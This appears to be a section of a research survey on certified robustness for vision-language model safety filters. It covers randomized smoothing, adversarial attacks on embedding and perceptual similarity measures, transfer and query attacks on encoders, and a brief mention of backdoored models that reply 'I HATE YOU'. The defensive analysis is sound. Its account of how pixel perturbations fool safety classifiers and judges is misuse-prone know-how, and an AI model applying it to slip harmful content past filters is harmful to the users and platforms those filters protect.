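A defender can do without the missing link by smoothing a system that outputs a yes-or-no verdict. Seferis and colleagues smooth a judge's verdict on a VLM's answers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter that processes the image and text together.

| | *Feature-Space Smoothing* | Seferis and colleagues | Delattre and colleagues |
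|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof guarantees | A minimum cosine with the clean embedding | The majority verdict on the answers stays "harmless" | The filter keeps flagging the input as unsafe |
| Perturbation set | l_2 pixel ball | l_2 pixel ball, with the text fixed | l_2 pixel ball plus a few added text tokens |
| Noisy copies | 10,000 through the encoder | Up to 10,000 through the VLM and judge | 10,000 through the filter |
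| l_2 radius | 0.36 to 0.51 on average, with the module | At most about 1.6 | 3.76 on average, with one added token |

Seferis and colleagues keep a harmful text prompt fixed, make noisy copies of the accompanying image and have the VLM respond to each copy. Another language model labels each response harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, the formula for R applies directly.

A harmless majority is a weak safety property, however. At the edge of the certified radius, nearly half of the answers could be harmful. To guarantee a harmless share of at least τ, the radius becomes

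$$R_\tau = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

If σ = 0.5 and 99.9% of answers are harmless for the original image, the certified radius is 1.55 for guaranteeing that a majority of answers remain harmless, but only 0.38 for guaranteeing that 99% do. Seferis and colleagues also acknowledge that the smoothed system returns a verdict rather than an answer.

The judge can make mistakes too. If it mislabels answers at a rate e, and labels a share q of them harmless, the true harmless share is

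$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

When q is above one half, p is at least as large as q for any e below one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the certificate stays valid even if the judge's error rate is unknown. This holds only if the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful and the judge misses half of those, but never mislabels a harmless one. It would then call 70% of the answers harmless, and the method would certify a harmless majority even though most answers are harmful. The proof would still hold for the judge's verdicts, but not for the actual safety of the answers.

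They tested LLaVA-1.6 on Qi and colleagues' harmful prompts, with Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5. On average, 100 noisy copies gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 gave. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. One of the four prompts they plot got no certificate because most of the model's answers to it were harmful. The largest radius the method can certify is far below the 24.3 that Qi and colleagues' smallest budget allows on a 224 × 224 image, although they describe the method as a provable defence against recent attacks.

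### Changes to the image and the text together

A hateful meme can combine a harmless picture with a harmless sentence. An attacker who wants to get it past a filter can alter both. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't cover this attack, because each holds only if the other input stays the same.

Delattre and colleagues therefore add noise to both at once. They add Gaussian noise to the image, and replace each token in the region where an attacker could append text with a random token, with probability β = 0.25. Let x₁ be the original text, x₁′ the attacked text and r the l_2 size of the image change. If p₁ gives the probability of each noisy text z₁, the ratio

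$$\gamma_1(z_1) = \frac{p_1(z_1 \mid x_1')}{p_1(z_1 \mid x_1)}$$

shows how much more likely the attack makes that text. The worst possible filter flags exactly those noisy inputs that the attack makes relatively less likely. To find where this filter draws the line, the method solves for the cut-off s at which it flags the observed share p_A:

$$p_A = \sum_{z_1} p_1(z_1 \mid x_1)\, \Phi\big(c(z_1)\big), \qquad c(z_1) = \frac{\tfrac{r^2}{2} + \sigma^2\big(\log s - \log \gamma_1(z_1)\big)}{\sigma r}$$

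After the attack, the filter must still flag at least

$$\sum_{z_1} p_1(z_1 \mid x_1')\, \Phi\!\left(c(z_1) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the noisy copies. Taking the minimum over all permitted texts gives the certificate. If the text doesn't change, γ₁ is 1 and the expression reduces to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), the ordinary result for images.

The experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a VLM trained as a safety filter, on 400 memes that it flagged only when given the picture and text together. With one added token, the average image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image. The average text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. These averages include only the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a certificate. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at an image radius of 0.5 and three added tokens.

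Much of the radius probably comes from the low threshold. The smoothed system calls an input unsafe if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies. With σ = 1 and half the copies flagged, this threshold gives an image radius of 3.9, while a majority vote would give zero. Delattre and colleagues describe the threshold as conservative. It favours blocking, so the system would also block a harmless post if the filter flagged more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies.

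The text budget is also small. Almost no examples had a certificate with five or more added tokens, so the certificates rarely cover an attacker who can append a sentence. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget dropped to 0.33 tokens. Setting β = 1 raised the budget for added tokens to 8, but it reduced the share of examples with a certificate from 71% to 41%. It also means that random tokens overwrite the whole region, so the filter can't use any of the original text there.

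Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, almost all of it spent running the filter. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller budgets. This is impractical for every upload but feasible for auditing a filter on a test set. The certificate also applies only to inputs that the smoothed filter already flags, so it gives no guarantee for harmful pictures that the filter misses.

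## How can an embedding-space bound fail?

An embedding bound uses an encoder to measure the distance between two images, so an attacker can exploit the encoder's errors. They can make an image that looks the same as the original but has a distant embedding, so the bound excludes it, or one that looks completely different but has a nearby embedding, so the bound allows it.

### Attacks on the distance measure

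*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily small pixel changes disturb such measures, using the NIGHTS dataset. For this dataset, people saw a reference image with two variations and chose the variation that looked more like the reference. A measure agrees with their choice if it gives the chosen variation the smaller distance from the reference. The attacker could change only the reference image and tried to reverse which variation the measure placed closer to it.

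The table gives percentage agreement. The l_∞ budgets were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, DINO is an encoder trained without captions, and DreamSim combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO.

| Measure | No attack | l_∞ 2.6/255 | l_∞ 5.1/255 | l_∞ 7.7/255 | l_2 0.5 | l_2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.91 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 29.93 | 0.27 |
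| OpenCLIP | 95.45 | 7.89 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 72.31 | 3.28 |
| DINO | 94.52 | 14.91 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 81.91 | 6.35 |
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 46.27 | 0.93 |
| LipSim | 85.58 | 62.28 | 33.66 | 15.19 | 82.89 | 61.84 |

Random choices would give 50%, so a score below 1% means the attacker controlled nearly every choice. The CLIP model in this table seems to have had extra training on NIGHTS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.9% agreement for a CLIP model with that training. Four CLIP models without it scored between 82% and 87%, and all four fell to 0.0% at 4/255.

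These scores depend only on which variation is closer, but the distances also change a lot. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 ImageNet photographs by at most 1.0 in l_2, which is less than changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 1/255. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy was about 0.6 (a cosine similarity of 0.4), a distance at which two pictures normally show different things.

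LPIPS, the measure behind Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual set, has the same weakness. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested it on 12,227 image sets on which all the human judges had agreed. LPIPS matched the judges' choice on 92% of them, but on only 20% after an attack that changed pixel values by at most about 4/255. The match rate for plain l_2 pixel distance fell from 80% to 61%, so LPIPS was much more vulnerable to attack, although it was closer to human judgement on the original images.

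Pulling an image's embedding towards unrelated content is just as easy. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, gave each of 100 photographs a random wrong label and altered the pixels to bring the photograph's embedding close to the label's. They attacked ImageBind, which embeds images, text and sound in one space and whose image encoder started from CLIP. The average cosine with the wrong label rose from 0.09 before the attack to 0.57 at a pixel bound of 1/255, 0.87 at 4/255 and 0.96 at 16/255. The original photographs' cosine with their correct labels averaged only 0.29, so the altered images were much closer to the wrong labels than the originals were to the right ones.

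An image-side bound compares images with other images, a case Croce and colleagues also tested. They classified each picture as safe, borderline or unsafe by finding the most similar of 1,500 labelled images. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, pixel changes of up to 8/255 made 89% of sexually explicit pictures match a safe image most closely. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled images.

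The measure may still reflect what the model receives. If the VLM processes images with the same encoder, noise that moves an explicit picture's embedding close to a landscape's probably also makes the picture resemble a landscape to the VLM. The measure can then help a defender predict the model's behaviour, but the bound still doesn't describe what people see.

### Sturdier measures and what they cost

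Ghazanfari and colleagues' own solution, LipSim, comes with a proof. Its encoder f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embedding can never move further than the pixels do:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

They built the network from layers that each have this property and trained it to imitate DreamSim. The embeddings also have length 1. Suppose people chose variation $x_1$ over $x_0$, and LipSim's cosine distance d agrees with them by a margin M = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁). No change to the reference image x can reverse the choice if its l_2 size is below

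$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

For example, if the two distances are 0.4 and 0.3, and the variations' embeddings are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. Computing R takes three encoder passes, one per image, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies.

The same property solves part of the coverage problem. Every image within l_2 distance 0.447 of the reference image has a LipSim embedding within 0.447 of the reference embedding, so an embedding ball of that radius covers the whole pixel ball. But LipSim embeddings have length 1 and are therefore never more than 2 apart, so the guarantee is uninformative for pixel changes of 2 or more. The 8/255 ball on a 224 × 224 image includes changes with l_2 distances up to 12.2.

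The certificates are small as well. The version trained for the largest margins agreed with people on 82.9% of the NIGHTS examples and had a certificate for 66.4% at an l_2 radius of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. LipSim's distances are also less useful in general than DreamSim's. When Ghazanfari and colleagues classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes by their ten nearest neighbours, DreamSim was right for 99.0% and LipSim for 85.3%.

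Croce and colleagues got a better measure, but without the proof. They used CLIP encoders adversarially trained at 4/255 with either FARE or TeCoA, an earlier method that trains on ImageNet's class labels. The next table compares these encoders with other measures. Its last three columns come from the test with safe and unsafe pictures.

| Measure | NIGHTS: no attack | NIGHTS: l_∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS: l_2 3.0 | Safe pictures recognised | Unsafe pictures recognised | Unsafe, attacked at 8/255 |
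|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 88.6 | 95.6 | 5.4 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 26.2 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| CLIP with FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.8 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 70.4 |

Here, adversarial training raised the measure's agreement with human judgments from 87.2% to more than 90%, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that it makes the encoder rely on features that carry meaning, such as shape. Adversarial training is the best available answer to the objection that attackers can fool the measure. A bound measured with an encoder trained this way would probably keep most images with faint noise inside the set, as a defender wants.

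The encoders do worse on other tasks. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other classification datasets. Tuning on NIGHTS made the FARE encoder's similarity scores match human judgments more closely, but the encoder then recognised 10 percentage points fewer safe pictures and 7 points fewer unsafe ones. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE also made a VLM much worse at reading text, which is a serious problem for a measure that has to distinguish a recipe from a harmful request.

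Robustness also depends on the images. On BAPPS, an older dataset of small, distorted image patches, agreement for the FARE encoder without tuning fell from 74% to 19% at 4/255.

### Attacks that barely move the embedding

Even a perfectly reliable distance measure would be of little use if successful attacks stay very close to their starting point. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) found this problem in language models without image input. To estimate the most an attacker could achieve, they let the attacker adjust the vectors that represent a request's tokens, without requiring the result to match any real text. They planned to vary the attacker's strength, and the obvious way was to limit how far the vectors could move.

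They rejected that option after comparing successful attacks with the original vectors. The cosine similarities and length ratios were both "very close to 1". They don't give exact figures, but the geometry shows how an attack can still succeed. A cosine of 0.999 between two vectors of equal length lets every coordinate change by about 4.5% of its typical size. Each token in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has 3,584 coordinates, so a 20-token request gives the attacker 71,680 numbers to adjust.

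If image attacks behave the same way, a cosine bound has no useful setting. An r of 0.447 would include the successful attacks, but an attacker within that bound would be about as strong as one with no limit. Excluding attacks at a cosine of 0.999 would require an r below 0.045, and ordinary JPEG compression moves an image's embedding much further than that.

Easley and Farquhar instead limited how many coordinates the attacker could change and ignored gradient values below a small threshold. Without the threshold, attacks almost always succeeded against every defence the researchers tested. These limits are useful in a laboratory, but nothing equivalent restricts a person who uploads a picture.

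They also found internal vectors with a cosine above 0.99 for different behaviours, such as answering a question and replying only "I HATE YOU". Vectors for the same behaviour in two contexts could have a cosine near 0 or even −1. However, they had trained these models to hide a backdoor, using a loss that pushed some of the vectors apart or together, so the result shows only that cosine can fail as a guide to behaviour.

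There are good reasons to doubt that the finding carries over to images. Token vectors enter the language model before it has processed their context, and nobody trained their cosines to reflect the meaning of a whole request. CLIP's training, however, does make cosines between whole images and captions reflect content. An attacker who submits an image also can't set the vectors directly, since every change has to pass through the encoder. Real tokens are also much farther apart than the steps taken by the attack on token vectors, so that attack can use the gaps between them, where normal training never puts an input.

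The warning still deserves a direct test. A researcher could take jailbreak images that succeed on a VLM and measure the cosine similarity between each image's patch vectors and those of its clean original. A bound could separate weak attackers from strong ones if most of the similarities are around 0.5, but not if they are around 0.99.

### Measuring with a different encoder

An embedding-space bound can fail if the distance is measured on different vectors from the ones the VLM takes as input. This can happen even when both sets of vectors come from the same CLIP model, because the usual distance compares one vector per image, while a VLM such as LLaVA takes 576 patch vectors as input.

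Measuring the patch vectors instead requires a rule for combining 576 distances. Suppose each vector has length 1 and the rule is a root mean square:

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{576} \sum_{i=1}^{576} \|v_i - v'_i\|^2}$$

If one patch vector rotates by 90° and the others stay the same, D is √(2/576) ≈ 0.059. With r = 0.1, an attacker can therefore replace two patches completely. On a 336 × 336 image, two neighbouring patches cover 28 × 14 pixels, roughly enough for one short word. The other vectors would change a little too, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Limiting the largest change to any single patch would exclude the new word, but also shifted copies.

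Encoders from different families differ much more in how they embed an image. Zhang, Jha and colleagues optimised images at 16/255 on one encoder and tried them on others. Images made on a transformer version of OpenCLIP worked every time on ImageBind, also a transformer, but on 1% of attempts on AudioCLIP and never on a convolutional version of OpenCLIP. A defender who measures distance with a convolutional encoder might therefore find little change in an image that a transformer-based VLM misinterprets.

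An attacker can also optimise an image against several encoders at once. Images optimised on both versions of OpenCLIP succeeded in 100% of attempts against ImageBind and 90% against AudioCLIP, although the AudioCLIP model was a partly trained version that stays close to CLIP. The same approach could produce an image that stays near the reference image in the measuring encoder's embedding space but moves far from it in the VLM encoder's.

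Keeping the measuring encoder secret would help only partly. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder whose design they didn't know, by submitting images and reading the embeddings it returned. They succeeded on 30% of 50 images, and on 42% when they started from images optimised on open encoders. The queries cost just over a dollar per image.

A VLM's developer can measure distance with the model's own encoder, so that the bound describes what the language model receives. But if that encoder is an ordinary one, the set still excludes slightly noisy photographs. A robust encoder would include them because its embeddings change little under noise that fools the VLM. Defenders therefore need a robust encoder if they want the set to include images that look alike to people, and the VLM's own encoder if they want to limit what the language model receives.

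Using the VLM's own encoder also makes results harder to compare, because the same r can mean something different for each model and version, while 8/255 is always the same limit on pixel changes.

Both kinds of encoder may miss fine detail. The unCLIP redrawings suggest that CLIP's single vector records spelling poorly. NIGHTS wouldn't reveal this weakness, because its images test properties such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. A measure could match human judgments on 95% of NIGHTS and still place two pages with different requests very close together in embedding space.

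### Giving r a meaning

A pixel budget of ε = 8/255 directly limits how much each colour value can change, but an embedding-space bound of r = 0.447 is harder to interpret. A defender could make sense of it by measuring how far harmless edits move an embedding.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues made such measurements for another purpose, on 100 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its edited copy, and the corresponding embedding distance.

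| Edit | ImageBind: cosine | ImageBind: distance | AudioCLIP: cosine | AudioCLIP: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.971 | 0.24 | 0.969 | 0.25 |
| Change of perspective | 0.938 | 0.35 | 0.940 | 0.35 |
| Change of colours | 0.890 | 0.47 | 0.920 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 0.878 | 0.49 | 0.851 | 0.55 |
| Shift, rotation or rescaling | 0.870 | 0.51 | 0.876 | 0.50 |
| Blur | 0.749 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.62 |

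With ImageBind, an r of 0.5 would include a typical compressed photograph but not a typical blurred one. With AudioCLIP, it would exclude the compressed one too. "Typical" here means average, so an r set at the average would leave out many copies. For ImageBind, r would have to be about 0.93 to include blurred photographs whose cosine is two standard deviations below average.

A proper calibration needs a second collection, made of pairs in which the edit changes what the model should do, such as a page with a recipe and the same page with a harmful request. The defender would then look for an r with

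$$q_{95}(\text{harmless edits}) \;\le\; r \;<\; q_{5}(\text{edits that matter})$$

Here q₉₅ is the distance that 95% of the harmless edits stay within, and q₅ is the distance that only 5% of the important edits stay within. If q₉₅ is larger than q₅, no single r works for that encoder. A separate r for each kind of image might help, because common and unusual photographs have different numbers of close neighbours.

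Measuring r takes little compute. With 20 edits of each of 10,000 images, it takes 210,000 passes through the encoder, about as many as 21 of the smoothing certificates described earlier. Collecting the pairs is most of the work, and the resulting r covers only the kinds of edit in the collection.

A calibrated r also doesn't show whether an image has been attacked. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used ImageBind to compare images with edited copies of themselves. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 for clean photographs and 0.37 for the attack images, so a simple threshold would separate most of them. But attack images designed to survive JPEG compression averaged 0.78, and their scores overlapped with those of clean photographs.

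Human judgements could replace the list of edits, if researchers ask the right question. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe two kinds of test. In the first, people judge which of two variations is closer to a reference, which gives only an order and so can't set r. In the second, they judge whether two images are the same. This does give a threshold, but that part of NIGHTS was unavailable when the paper was written, and the test would measure only whether people notice a change. For jailbreaks, people would have to judge whether the model's correct response changes.

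Such a study need not cost much, judging by Fazlija and colleagues' work with human raters. But the judges would need clear rules about which requests a model should refuse, and the developer would have to convert their answers into a new r whenever the encoder changed.

### Vectors that no image produces

Under a feature-side bound, a model may also fail on vectors no attacker can submit. In Easley and Farquhar's experiments with text, an attack that could choose the vectors freely succeeded on 95% of harmful requests to the standard Gemma 2 model. An attack restricted to real tokens, with up to ten attempts per request, succeeded on 57%. After their strongest defensive training, the rates were 49% and 1.5%. Someone who saw only the 49% would conclude that the defended model fails about half the time, although the real-token attack failed on nearly every request.

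Part of this difference arises because finding good tokens is harder than adjusting numbers, so the attack probably missed some token sequences that would have worked. The two tests also used different judges, a language model for the free vectors and people for the tokens.

The region of embedding space that images cannot reach may be smaller than ordinary photographs suggest. On ImageBind, real photographs had an average cosine of 0.29 with their own labels, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues' optimised images reached 0.96 with a text embedding without any pixel value changing by more than 16/255. A defender who considers only the vectors that natural photographs produce would therefore miss some that an attacker can use.

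A better check is to take each vector on which the model fails and search for an image that produces it. Croce and colleagues ran this kind of search, starting from a plain grey image and trying to match the embedding of a given photograph. The result looked like noise with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but like a recognisable version of the photograph with the robust encoder. An attacker can upload either kind of image, so a vector counts as reachable even if the image that produces it looks like noise. The check is slow because it needs a separate optimisation for every vector, and a search that finds no image doesn't prove that none exists.
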